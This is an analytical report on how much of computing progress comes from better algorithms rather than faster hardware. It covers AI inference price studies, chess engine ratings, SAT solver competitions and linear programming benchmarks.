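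Heim left this split open in 2021 and warned against attributing all growth beyond Moore's law to spending, because AI researchers had also switched from general-purpose processors to graphics chips. Graphics chips do many calculations in parallel, which suits neural networks, so the switch increased compute per dollar far more than transistor counts would suggest. The gain was largely one-time, and hardware's share of the growth was probably larger during the switch than it is now.

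### From the price of an answer to algorithmic progress

Most developers charge business customers by the token, a chunk of text that is usually a few letters or a short word. Customers pay for the tokens the model reads and those it writes. Using a trained model is called inference, and its price depends on software as well as chips.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to work backward from these prices to algorithmic progress. They used archived web pages to find the lowest price for each model between April 2024 and November 2025. They then multiplied it by the number of tokens the model used on each of three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions), mock papers for the AIME (a mathematics competition) and SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software). This gave the cost of running each benchmark, which they used in the regression

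log(cost) = a + b × log(score / (1 − score)) + c × time

This is a hedonic regression in which the score measures quality and a steady trend replaces the separate yearly values. Because the score cannot exceed 100 per cent, the regression transforms it so that a rise from 90 to 95 per cent counts almost four times as much as a rise from 50 to 55.

In their main analysis, Gundlach and colleagues dropped every model that an earlier one beat on both cost and score. Among the remaining models, the cost of a given score fell each year by a factor of 5.3 on GPQA Diamond, 11.7 on AIME and 4.7 on SWE-bench Verified. The SWE-bench figure comes from only 13 data points, and its 90 per cent interval ranges from a rise in cost to a 32-fold fall.

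A price can fall because the seller accepts a smaller profit, so Gundlach and colleagues next looked only at open-weight models. The developers of these models publish the parameters, and any company with enough chips can run the models and sell access to them. Competition should therefore keep prices close to the cost of the hardware. Finally, they divided the fall in price by the improvement in hardware, which leaves the part they attribute to algorithms.

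| Annual factor | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in cost, all best-value models | 5.3× | 11.7× |
| Fall in cost, open-weight best-value models | 4.6× | 4.7× |
| Ratio of the two, a rough measure of shrinking profit margins | 1.2× | 2.5× |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.43× | 1.43× |
| Algorithms (open-weight fall divided by hardware) | 3.2× | 3.3× |

"Algorithms" here means all software progress, including distillation (training a small model to imitate a large one) and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token.

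The hardware figure comes from Rahman's estimate, which Gundlach and colleagues read as a 30 per cent annual fall in cost, giving a factor of 1 / 0.7, or 1.43. If the estimate instead means a 30 per cent rise in performance per dollar, the factor is 1.3 and the algorithmic estimates become 3.5× and 3.6×. This difference is small compared with the statistical uncertainty, as the 90 per cent intervals run from about 1.5× to 7× on GPQA Diamond and from 1.4× to 8× on AIME.

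Excluding the poor-value models affects the estimate more. When Gundlach and colleagues kept all the open-weight models, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, less than hardware improvements alone should have produced. Taken literally, this result means that software became 15 per cent less efficient each year. They argue that developers also design models for speed or for abilities that these benchmarks do not test. That is reasonable, but it means the 3× estimate describes the best-value models on a particular test and may not apply to software in general.

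The method also assumes that profit margins on open-weight models stayed the same, and that sellers' costs followed the price of new chips. If competition grew over these 19 months, some of the 3× comes from falling margins. Gundlach and colleagues cite as support the 3.1-fold gain that *Intelligence per Watt* attributes to better models. But that gain took two years, so the annual rate is about 1.8×.

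Even a perfect estimate would measure how efficiently models run, which can differ from how efficiently they are trained. A developer can train a small model for much longer than usual, or distil it from a large one, so that it is cheap to run but takes a lot of compute to train. The price of its answers then falls, although nobody has found a way to reach the same performance with less training compute. So it is partly a coincidence that 3× is also a common estimate of yearly software progress in training.

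### Why other estimates are faster or slower

Epoch AI has reported much faster falls in price. Its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* says the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. According to Zhu, the underlying study by Ben Cottier and colleagues found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level of performance. Stanford's AI Index, quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, found that the price of performance at the level of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens in 23 months. That is a factor of about 19 a year, in the lower part of the study's range.

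One reason for the gap is that newer models often use more tokens for each answer, as when reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps. If the price per token falls tenfold but the model uses four times as many tokens, the answer is only 2.5 times cheaper. According to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026), Anthropic charged 75 per cent less with Claude Fable 5.1 for storing text that the model will reuse, but the average cost of a test task rose from $3.14 with Fable 5 to $3.69 because the new model's reasoning and answers cost more. Programs that write software on their own use even more tokens. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) explains that they repeatedly feed the same accumulated text into the model, which makes them far more expensive than a chat about code, even with a discount for repeated text.

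Token counts cannot be the whole explanation, though. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) describes a newer Epoch AI study of the price of whole answers, which still fell 13× a year. For five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, the researchers looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score at each date. Costs fell 7× to 10× a year on the games and 16× to 19× on mathematics.

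How fast the cost of reaching a score falls depends heavily on which score is chosen. When a level of performance is new, its cost falls by 66 per cent a quarter, or 75× a year. Two years later, it falls by 32 per cent a quarter, or 4.7× a year. In one case, a 75 per cent score on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents a question with an OpenAI model from January 2025 and 0.04 cents with another less than 18 months later. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern, with falls of 31× a year for the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7× for the lowest. Any average therefore depends on how many newly reached scores it includes.

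Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competitors catch up. This premium could explain much of the difference. Suppose that in a year, better chips reduce the cost of an answer 1.3× and better software reduces it 3×, for a combined 3.9×. If the developer first charges four times its cost and a year later only 1.2 times, the price falls 13×. The price cannot fall that much again the following year, because almost no margin is left to cut.

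If that explanation is right, prices for the older levels better reflect how fast costs are falling. Their prices fall 4.7× a year, almost the same rate as for open-weight models in *The Price of Progress*, as one would expect if competition had removed most of the margin in both cases. But older levels are also easier, and their prices may fall more slowly because the small models that reach them have less room to shrink.

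Roodman and Bye also say that AI prices are falling six times faster than the price of compute did. The compute series stops in 2001, as Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out. The ratio appears to compare logarithmic rates, which implies that compute per dollar grew about 1.5× a year, close to what Nordhaus found. Compute per dollar for AI chips is now growing 1.3× a year, so AI prices are falling nearly ten times as fast as the price of that compute.

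Zhu finds a much slower decline. He combined 4,605 benchmark scores into a single capability scale and compared it with the listed token prices of hundreds of models. Between January 2025 and July 2026, a matched-model index fell by 7 per cent a year, while the hedonic index fell by 40 per cent, or 1.7× a year, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.1× to 2.4×. The average listed price rose slightly, and the whole decline came from more capable models entering at similar prices. Half of it occurred in February and September 2025, when new arrivals included DeepSeek-R1 and the smaller versions of GPT-5. The index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

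The main difference is that Zhu gives every listing equal weight, including those that are poor value, while Epoch AI tracks the lowest price for reaching a given score. This does not fully explain the difference in their results, because even the lowest token price among models above the median capability of January 2025 fell only about 1.6× a year. But the hedonic index for 56 models with usage data from a single marketplace in 2025 fell 7× a year, or about 22× when Zhu weighted each model by the number of tokens customers used. The subset is small and he used a simpler regression for it, but the result suggests that prices fell fastest for the models customers used most.

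The capability scale adds more uncertainty because some models may have seen benchmark questions during training, which would make their scores misleading. Zhu found suspicious patterns in six of the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models on his scale. Removing those six benchmarks hardly changed the ranking of models, but it changed the distances between them, which a hedonic index depends on. The estimated annual fall in price ranged from 1.4× to 2.4× across the two sets of benchmarks and three ways of handling measurement error.

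| Study | What it prices | Fall a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cottier and colleagues | Tokens from the cheapest model at a given score | 9× to 900× |
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest answer at a given score | 13× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Whole benchmark, best-value models | 5× to 12× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Whole benchmark, open-weight best-value models | About 4.7× |
| Zhu, hedonic | Tokens at a given capability, all listed models | 1.7× |
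| Zhu, matched models | Tokens from the same model | 1.07× |

Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task. He published a result in August 2026 but withdrew it in a revised version because the data could not support it. The index falls by 38 per cent a year when calculated one way but rises when calculated in two other ways, and all the intervals include zero. The main weakness is that a testing company measured the token counts only once, in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to assume that each model had always used the same number of tokens. His data also cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's study, so they cannot confirm or refute that study's figure of 13×.

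### Paying more for better answers

The cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score is falling, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best-performing model rose between 3× and 18× a year, depending on the benchmark. Laboratories and their customers can thus get better performance by spending more per answer, just as laboratories can with larger training runs.

Gundlach and colleagues reversed the regression to estimate how much of the improvement came from extra spending, comparing how quickly scores rose with and without holding cost constant. On GPQA Diamond, the transformed score of the best-value models rose by 1.30 a year, but by only 0.68 at constant cost, so about half of the progress was associated with extra spending. On AIME, holding cost constant lowered the rate only from 2.6 to 2.2. For the seven models that set records on GPQA Diamond, holding cost constant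 made no difference, but the effects of cost and time are hard to separate with so few models.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the cost of each task has risen mainly because models now complete longer tasks. For tasks that they complete half the time, current frontier models cost roughly 3 per cent as much as a person, and this share has not increased as models have improved. Longer tasks may well explain the rising cost of long software projects, but they cannot explain the rising cost of record scores on GPQA Diamond, where the questions have stayed the same and models now use many more tokens on each one.

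## Long records of progress in chess, solvers and factoring

Price records for AI services cover only a few years, but chess programs have had ratings since the 1960s, and there are also long records for Go, logic problems and industrial planning. These records span many doublings of hardware speed, so they should provide more evidence about what software contributed over the long run.

### Subtracting the effect of hardware

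The AI Impacts agenda proposed subtracting the estimated effect of faster hardware from such records and crediting the rest to software. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) already contained most of the numbers needed to try this on chess.

Chess programs have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. A lead of 100 points means scoring about 64 per cent against the weaker player. On the list kept by the Swedish Chess Computer Association, the best program gained about 50 points a year from 1985 to 2007, or 1,100 points in all. A rule of thumb on chess forums was that doubling a processor's speed adds 60 points. If speed doubled every two years, then

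hardware's contribution = 11 doublings × 60 points = 660 points

software's contribution = 1,100 − 660 = 440 points

Hardware would get 60 per cent of the credit and software 40 per cent.

The split depends heavily on the figure of 60 points per doubling of speed. In the 1970s Ken Thompson played versions of his program Belle against each other and found that searching one move deeper added about 200 points. Each extra move of depth takes about six times the speed, so a doubling was worth about 77 points, and hardware's share would be 77 per cent. In 2008 the Swedish association moved to computers with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system, and the average program gained 120 points. Grace estimated that the cores and the operating system explained most of the gain, which left at most 30 points for the doubling of speed. At 30 points, hardware's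 share would be 30 per cent.

Part of this disagreement is probably real. Thompson found that the gain from searching deeper shrank once a program's rating passed 2,000, which the best programs reached around 1980. A figure from the 1970s therefore overstates hardware's contribution to later progress, and a figure from 2008 understates its contribution to earlier progress. AI Impacts had warned of this problem with estimates over long periods. Grace called the chess estimates very noisy but consistent with hardware accounting for about half of the progress.

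The Swedish list also shows how easily the effects of hardware and software get mixed up. Its top rating jumped in late 2008, when the hardware changed, but a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, joined the list at the same time. Two other rating lists jumped then without any change of hardware, so the new program must have contributed as well.

### Grace's six domains

Grace looked for similar evidence in six areas, with chess and Go together forming one of them.

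| Area | Main evidence | Pace of progress | Hardware and software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Rating lists | 50 Elo points a year | About half each, very noisy |
| Go | Server ratings and matches against people | One handicap stone a year | About half each |
| SAT solving | Competitions in 2007, 2009 and 2011 | 12 to 29% less time a year | Software only, on similar machines |
| Factoring | Largest number factored | 5.5 digits a year | Unclear |
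| Physics simulations | A chart from a 2004 report | Exponential growth in effective speed | About half each |
| Operations research | 1,852 planning problems | Speed roughly doubled each year | Software only |
| Machine learning | Speech, translation and vision tests | Shrinking gains in accuracy | No split |

Her main finding was that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100 per cent as large as gains from hardware. On a logarithmic scale, software therefore accounts for between a third and a half of the combined progress from both.

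Go fits the headline result fairly well. In the middle of the range, each doubling of computation added about 100 Elo points. If a stone is also worth about 100 points and hardware doubles every two years, hardware accounts for half a stone of improvement a year. But the gain per doubling shrinks as programs get stronger. The number of doublings is also uncertain, because many teams used more powerful machines for important tournaments.

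The SAT competitions give cleaner evidence because the organisers ran all the programs on the same machines in 2007 and 2009, and on fairly similar ones in 2011. For 189 industrial and handcrafted problems that appeared in consecutive competitions, the best time fell by an average of 19 per cent a year, so solvers became 1.23 times as fast each year. A computer that doubles in speed every two years becomes 1.41 times as fast each year, so software's gain was about 60 per cent of hardware's on a logarithmic scale. The rate varied from 13 per cent a year between the first two competitions to 36 per cent between the next two. Grace's summary gives a range of only 5 to 15 per cent a year for SAT, which does not match her tables and would put software's gain at less than half of hardware's.

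Progress in factoring, or finding the prime numbers that multiply to give a larger number, is much harder to interpret. The record rose from about 20 digits in the 1970s to 222 digits, but the computation used for each record also grew about ten-thousand-fold after 1990. Separating the effect of better methods from that of more computation requires knowing how much extra computation each digit should take with a fixed method, and Grace found no good figure for this.

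The physics chart comes from a report arguing for more support for large simulations, so Grace suspected that its examples were chosen to show fast progress. In an example even more favourable to software, the same report credits faster computers with a factor of 1,000 in simulations of magnetic materials between 1970 and 1995, and better methods with a further factor of 10 million.

Grace's best evidence in operations research concerns mixed-integer programming, which looks for the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers. Software improved faster than hardware in this area, well above the headline range. The records for employee scheduling covered 48 benchmarks and 16 algorithms, but most combinations were missing, so no rate of improvement could be estimated.

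Grace had no estimate of hardware's share of progress in machine learning, the area most relevant to AI. One anecdote suggests why an estimate would have been difficult to get. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton's team won an image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15 per cent, when others had about 25 per cent. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the method they used, told a colleague of Grace's that the method was old. He credited the victory to a very efficient implementation on graphics chips, a large dataset and eight months of trying out improvements. The gain came from combining these things, and subtracting the usual effect of a slightly faster machine would not have separated their contributions.

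The evidence for the headline claim therefore comes mainly from two board games and a chart in an advocacy document, with some support from SAT. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* repeats the claim "with low confidence". It certainly can't be applied to AI today as a constant. At the rates quoted earlier for language models, 3× a year for software and 1.3× for compute per dollar, software's gain is about four times hardware's on a logarithmic scale.

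### The 43-million-fold speedup

*Designing a Digital Future*, a December 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, makes a much more dramatic claim about linear programming. This method finds the best values for many quantities at once, such as how much of each product to make, when the goal and the limits are all linear formulas. In an example the report credits to the mathematician Martin Grötschel, a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and algorithms of 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 to this 43-million-fold improvement, and better algorithms contributed a factor of about 43,000.

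The 43,000 figure comes from a measurement described in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*, a set of slides by Robert Bixby (2015), who helped to create the commercial solver CPLEX. The test problem had 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. In November 2002 Bixby started the original 1988 version of CPLEX on a then-modern computer with a 2 GHz processor, and it finished after 29.8 days. The 1997 version took 1.5 hours and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds, which makes the 2003 version about 43,500 times as fast as the 1988 version.

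The 82 years seem to be calculated, since 29.8 days multiplied by 1,000 is almost exactly 82 years. So the figure combines a careful measurement of one problem with a round number for the improvement in processors. "Algorithms" is also used broadly here, since the gain must have come from better implementation. Bixby notes that the algorithm was still the primal simplex method that George Dantzig invented in 1947.

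This problem was unusually favourable to software. Grötschel (2014), in *Future perspectives of optimization*, reproduced Bixby's general figures for linear programming between 1988 and 2004, a 3,300-fold speedup from algorithms and a 1,600-fold speedup from machines. Software therefore accounts for 52 per cent of the progress on a logarithmic scale, compared with 61 per cent in the council's example. The 3,300 may itself be generous, because it compares the primal simplex method in the old software with the best of three methods in the new. Giving the old software the same choice would be fairer. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022) takes this approach, comparing the best available old solver for each problem with the best new one.

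Other problems improved far less. Bixby (2009) reports that the time to solve a set of next-day planning problems fell from over 40 hours with the 1988 version of CPLEX to 18 minutes with the 1994 version and 12 minutes with the 2004 version. This is a speedup of a little over 200 times in 16 years, almost all of it in the first six. Bixby also saw little progress in linear programming after 2004, so the council's example ends just as the period of rapid progress did.

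The council also cited a 30,000-fold algorithmic gain in mixed-integer programming between 1991 and 2008. Grötschel (2024), in *Optimization and OR*, put the gain by 2023 at about 6.4 million-fold, excluding faster computers. The pace slowed from about 1.8× a year before 2008 to about 1.4× afterward.

Most of these measurements come from people who develop the software. Bixby (2002) relied mainly on CPLEX, although he thought that other solvers had improved similarly. This is a reason to be cautious about generalising from the numbers, though it does not make them wrong. The council called its case "just one example" but used it to support a claim about "many areas". *A World Run on Algorithms* (Atlantic Council, 2013) later described the same case as "a standard optimization problem" and cited it as evidence that algorithms in general had far outpaced Moore's law.

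### A broader sample from textbooks

People notice and write about problems on which progress has been fast, so famous examples tend to exaggerate the typical rate. In Grace's SAT data, one problem that a researcher had listed to illustrate rapid progress took 1,805 seconds to solve in 1994 and 0.01 seconds in 2001, a speedup of 5.6× a year. Faster computers may explain some of that speedup, but the repeated competition problems improved only 1.23× a year. Grace therefore recommended giving more weight to competitions and to problems chosen before anyone knew how much progress there would be.

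Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, tried to avoid the problem by drawing their sample from textbooks. They used 57 textbooks from 11 areas of computing, generally one for each area and decade since the 1960s, and traced the algorithms' history through more than 1,137 research papers. This gave them 113 families of algorithms that solve the same problem, such as sorting a list.

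They measured speed by how the worst-case number of operations grows with the size of the problem, n. Suppose an early method takes n² operations and a later one takes n × log₂(n). The later method is about 100 times as fast for a list of 1,000 items, about 50,000 times as fast for a million and about 33 million times as fast for a billion. Spread over 40 years, the same invention counts as annual progress of 12, 31 or 54 per cent, depending on the length of the list.

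Size has a similar effect on their results for the 110 families whose rates they could calculate.

| Problem size | Median improvement a year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Just under half of the algorithm families improved little or not at all, while 14 per cent improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year, typically because a new method made a previously impractical problem manageable. The median family improved faster than hardware only when the problem had about a trillion items. Algorithms have therefore not beaten Moore's law for most textbook problems of ordinary size, though they have for a large minority.

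Problem size also complicates the split between hardware and software. Bigger computers let people tackle bigger problems, on which an existing algorithm saves more computation. Some apparent software progress therefore depends on hardware growth, which might partly explain why hardware and software sometimes seem to improve at similar rates.

This sample has its own biases, since textbook writers may prefer problems with an interesting history of improvement. Operation counts can also differ greatly from running times. Sherry and Thompson drop constant multipliers, so a method that takes 1,000 × n operations counts the same as one that takes n. For the 65 per cent of families where they could reconstruct the constants in the first and last algorithms, including them made almost no difference. One exception is a family of fast methods for multiplying matrices, whose constants are so large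 that, as far as Sherry and Thompson know, nobody has used them in practice.

Worst-case counts can also miss important practical progress. Bixby's 43,500-fold speedup would not count by this measure, because the program still used the simplex method and its worst case was no better. Programs also improve through many small changes that leave the worst case the same, which may be why Grace found fairly smooth progress over several years, whereas Sherry and Thompson found rare, large jumps.

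The most important limitation for AI is that Sherry and Thompson included only algorithms that guarantee an exact answer. This excludes neural network training, which searches for parameters that work well enough, with no guarantee of finding the best ones. They also did not count gains from spreading the same work over many processors or running it on graphics chips. They suggest that better algorithms have been particularly important in machine learning because its datasets are large, but this cannot be tested with their data.

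## Direct comparisons of old and new software

Long-term records show how old software performed on old machines and how new software performs on new ones. Separating the contributions of hardware and software also requires running the old software on new machines and the new software on old ones.

| | Old hardware | New hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Old software | Starting point | What faster machines alone would have achieved |
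| New software | What better software alone would have achieved | Current performance |

Moving across a row shows what hardware adds, and moving down a column shows what software adds. If software adds more on the new machine than on the old one, the difference is a joint gain, which Shapley's rule splits evenly between hardware and software. Historical records supply only the top-left and bottom-right cells. The chess estimates based on 60 points per doubling of speed, for example, used that assumed rate to fill in a third cell.

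### Logic problems and industrial planning

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) tested all four combinations of old and new software and hardware. It ran three SAT solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 on both a 1999 Pentium III computer and a 2019 server. Each solver had 15 minutes per problem on a set of 200 problems, which came mainly from competitions in 2009 and 2012.

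| Problems solved, out of 200 | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Average old solver | 53 | 80 |
| Average new solver | 94 | 191 |
| At least one old solver | 87 | 124 |
| At least one new solver | 124 | 198 |

For the average solver, better software alone adds 41 solved problems and better hardware alone adds 27, but both together add 138. About half of the progress is therefore a joint gain from combining the two. Software's share is 30 per cent if it is counted first and 80 per cent if it is counted second, and Shapley's rule gives 55 per cent. In the lower half of the table, hardware and software contribute exactly the same amount. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware, which is fair, though the joint gain is at least as striking.

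Some of that joint gain comes from counting solved problems instead of measuring speed. Suppose an old solver on an old machine needs 100 times the time limit to solve a problem. A machine 10 times as fast doesn't solve it in time, and neither does software 20 times as fast, but the two together do. The count then shows a joint gain even though the speedups just multiply.

The rest probably reflects how well each program suits each machine. MapleSat19, which won the 2019 competition, solved 195 problems on the new machine but only 77 on the old one, where the slightly older Glucose solved 106. Fichte and colleagues suspect that MapleSat19's developers had tuned it to modern hardware. The old solvers differed even more in how much they gained from the new machine, which raised siege from 37 problems to 93 but Grasp only from 73 to 76.

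Several design choices also affect the split. Fichte and colleagues limited every solver to 512 MB of memory and used only solvers that work on one step at a time. This understates hardware's contribution because it excludes the benefits of the server's larger memory and its ability to run many calculations in parallel. They also left three weaker solvers from around 1998 to 2000 out of the old team, because even the best of them solved only 19 problems on the new machine. Including them would have made software's contribution look larger.

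*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, by Thorsten Koch and colleagues, reports speedups for solvers used in industrial planning. Hardware became about 20 times as fast over the two decades. Software became about 9 times as fast for linear programming and about 50 times as fast for mixed-integer programming, for total speedups of about 180 and 1,000 times. On a logarithmic scale, software contributed 42 per cent of the total speedup for linear programming and 57 per cent for mixed-integer programming. The totals are the products of the separate hardware and software speedups, so they don't include any extra gain from using new hardware and new software together.

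These averages hide very large differences between problems. Koch and colleagues warn that the averages considerably understate software progress, because they leave out the many problems that now take seconds but that the old programs could not solve in any reasonable time. The measured contribution of software therefore depends on whether the test problems suit the old program or the new one.

### Chess programs on each other's machines

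In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed an experiment to distinguish software that is better on any machine from software that is better only because its developers designed it for bigger ones. He offered a prize of up to $10,000 for carrying it out. The experiment first measures how much less compute a new program needs to match an old program running on the old program's usual machine. It then measures how much more compute the old program needs to match the new one running on a modern machine. If both differences are 100-fold, the new software reduces the compute needed by a factor of 100 at either scale. If they are 100-fold and 10,000-fold, much of the apparent progress is adaptation to bigger computers.

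In the LessWrong post *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke asked how slow a computer could be and still play chess at the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. Deep Blue was a supercomputer with 480 special-purpose chess chips. Hippke estimated that Stockfish 8, a free program from 2016, would reach Kasparov's rating on an ordinary 486 PC from 1994.

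Hippke estimated Stockfish's strength on a 486 without running it on one. He played Stockfish against slower versions of itself, limiting how many positions it could examine, and then worked out which old computers could have examined that many. He also let the program use 1 GB of memory, which almost no 486 had. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) replaced general measures of processor speed with recorded speeds of Stockfish, which moved the estimated date when a PC could have run Stockfish at Kasparov's level to 1997. Programs of the time reached that level on PCs only around 2006, so better software had the same effect as about ten years of hardware progress. The exact year is still doubtful, because Hippke lists a 1995 Pentium at 6,200 positions a second, and at the 22.5 seconds a move he assumed, his own results would already put Stockfish above Kasparov.

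The same experiment shows that the gain from faster hardware depends on the starting speed. Doubling the number of positions per move from about 4,300 to 8,500 added 335 Elo points, while doubling it from 8.7 million to 17.5 million added 14. Rules of thumb such as 60 points per doubling hold only in a narrow range of speeds.

Chess engines that use neural networks do less well on slow hardware. Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network to judge positions, needs about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3,000 on a slow machine. Some old computers may not be able to run its larger networks at all. Even if a programmer in the 1990s had thought of Leela's design, it would have been much less useful then than it is now.

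For the other half of Christiano's experiment, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021) compared Stockfish 3 from 2013 with Stockfish 13 from 2021. The old version needed about 32 times as much compute to match the new one. The new version matched the old one with about a thirtieth of the compute, although Hippke checked this with only ten games. The two factors are almost the same, so there is no sign that Stockfish's progress in those eight years came from adapting to bigger computers.

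Comparable processors became about 8 times as fast over the same period. An 8-fold increase in compute closed half of the 379-point gap between the two versions on an independent rating list. The same increase closed only 30 per cent of the 631-point gap that Stockfish's developers found by playing versions against each other, a method that exaggerates differences. Software contributed 62 per cent of the progress when measured in doublings of compute instead of rating points, with five doublings from software and three from hardware.

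A longer comparison pairs Stockfish 13 with Rebel 6, a leading program of the mid-1990s. On the same modern machine, Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games and lost the rest, which implies a rating difference of about 941 points. This puts Rebel at about 2,689 on the modern machine, compared with 2,415 on a Pentium from 1994. The modern machine, which was about 200 times as fast, therefore added 274 points. The total gap between Rebel on the old machine and Stockfish on the new one is 1,215 points, so Hippke credited 23 per cent to hardware and 77 per cent to software.

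The split is more even when measured in compute instead of rating points. Stockfish 13 could match Rebel with about one 800th of the compute, which makes software's contribution a factor of 800, compared with 200 for hardware. On a logarithmic scale, software's share is only 56 per cent. Rating points favour software because each doubling of speed adds fewer points to an old program's rating than the one before. Hippke drew a similar conclusion and put hardware's share at about 50 per cent over 10 years and 22 per cent over 25.

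His calculation also counts hardware first. Counting software first would require a rating for Stockfish 13 on the 1994 Pentium, which he did not measure. A rough substitute is the loss of about 440 points that Stockfish 8 suffered when Hippke cut its compute 200-fold. If Stockfish 13 lost the same amount, hardware's share would rise to 36 per cent and software's would fall to 64. Stockfish 13 would also gain about 165 points more than Rebel from the same improvement in hardware. Part of the progress would therefore be a joint gain, though a much smaller part than with SAT solvers.

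### Fixed targets in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers usually fix a level of performance and measure how much compute it takes to reach it at different dates. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) uses the accuracy of AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest. Training a network to that accuracy took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012. Moore's law would have made a given amount of compute about 11 times cheaper over the same period. Software therefore improved by about 1.7× a year and hardware by 1.4×, so software accounts for 61 per cent of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale.

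The 44× includes no gains from hardware, because Hernandez and Brown counted operations, and a faster chip does not reduce the number of operations a method needs. The 11× gain from hardware multiplies the 44×, so at Moore's-law prices it would have become about 480 times cheaper to train a network to AlexNet's accuracy.

Counting operations also leaves out some software progress. In one of the post's examples, rewriting a simulation in a faster programming language and tuning it slightly made it about 100 times as fast. The gain came largely from doing similar calculations more efficiently, so a count of the necessary arithmetic would miss most of it.

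Hernandez and Brown also point out that they measured progress on a capability only after someone had demonstrated it. Their figure therefore shows how much less compute was needed to repeat an old achievement, which corresponds to the half of Christiano's experiment that scales the new program down. It does not show how much compute the methods of 2012 would have needed to match a network from 2019, or whether any amount would have been enough.

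In a more recent example, Cunningham and colleagues write that the time needed to train a language model to the same level of error as OpenAI's GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019, when GPT-2 was released, and 2026. That is about 2.5× a year, which they credit to algorithmic progress. But training time, unlike a count of operations, also falls when chips get faster or when a laboratory uses more of them. Cunningham and colleagues do not say which machines they compare, so it is unclear whether their figure excludes hardware gains. If it includes hardware gains of 1.3× a year, software contributed a factor of about 110, or 2.0× a year. If newer chips sped up this kind of training by more than that, software contributed less.

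GPT-2 is also tiny by current standards, and methods that train a small network quickly may help more or less at the scale of a frontier model. But the GPT-2 comparison avoids the bias that Heim noticed in comparisons like the one with AlexNet, because people competing to reach GPT-2's level in the least time tune their methods for that goal.

### Language models with similar compute

Sometimes an older and a newer model happen to have used similar amounts of training compute, which is the kind of natural experiment that AI Impacts hoped to find. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-3, from 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. The newer model does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

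Epoch AI converted the difference in scores into a rate by looking at how MMLU scores rose with compute among GPT models that do not reason step by step. It used that relationship to estimate roughly how much more compute an older method would have needed to reach the newer score. This gave software progress of about 2× to 5× a year, which compounds to about 30-fold to 3,000-fold over five years. The total is therefore very uncertain even with a well-matched pair.

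The two models also differed in more than their training algorithms. gpt-oss-20b writes out its reasoning before it answers, so it uses more compute on each question. Its developers also had better training data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for most software progress. They may also have optimized the model more for common benchmarks. The comparison is therefore evidence of rapid software progress in the broad sense, but it provides little evidence about algorithms alone.

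The comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 is less certain. OpenAI released both in 2025, and outside estimates suggest that GPT-5, the later and generally stronger model, used less training compute. If so, better software more than made up for the smaller training run. But OpenAI has not published the training compute for either model. GPT-5's better scores also partly reflect more compute per answer, because it can reason at length before answering and GPT-4.5 does not. The comparison is evidence that capability can rise without a larger training run, but it is too uncertain to use for estimating an annual rate of software progress.

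### Why the re-enactments remain undone

Nobody appears to have done the two re-enactments that made up most of the hours in the AI Impacts agenda. In one, today's experts would write the best possible solver for a 1999 computer, and in the other, someone with only 1990s knowledge would write one for a modern server. The chess and SAT studies only moved finished programs from one machine to another.

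An expert working on an old machine could probably beat the results so far. Hippke guessed that Stockfish would perform a few times better on old hardware if it were adapted to it. AI Impacts wanted to see modern software optimised for old machines, but Fichte and colleagues decided against repeating their challenge as an open contest because developers would then optimise modern solvers in this way, which they thought would be unfair to the old solvers.

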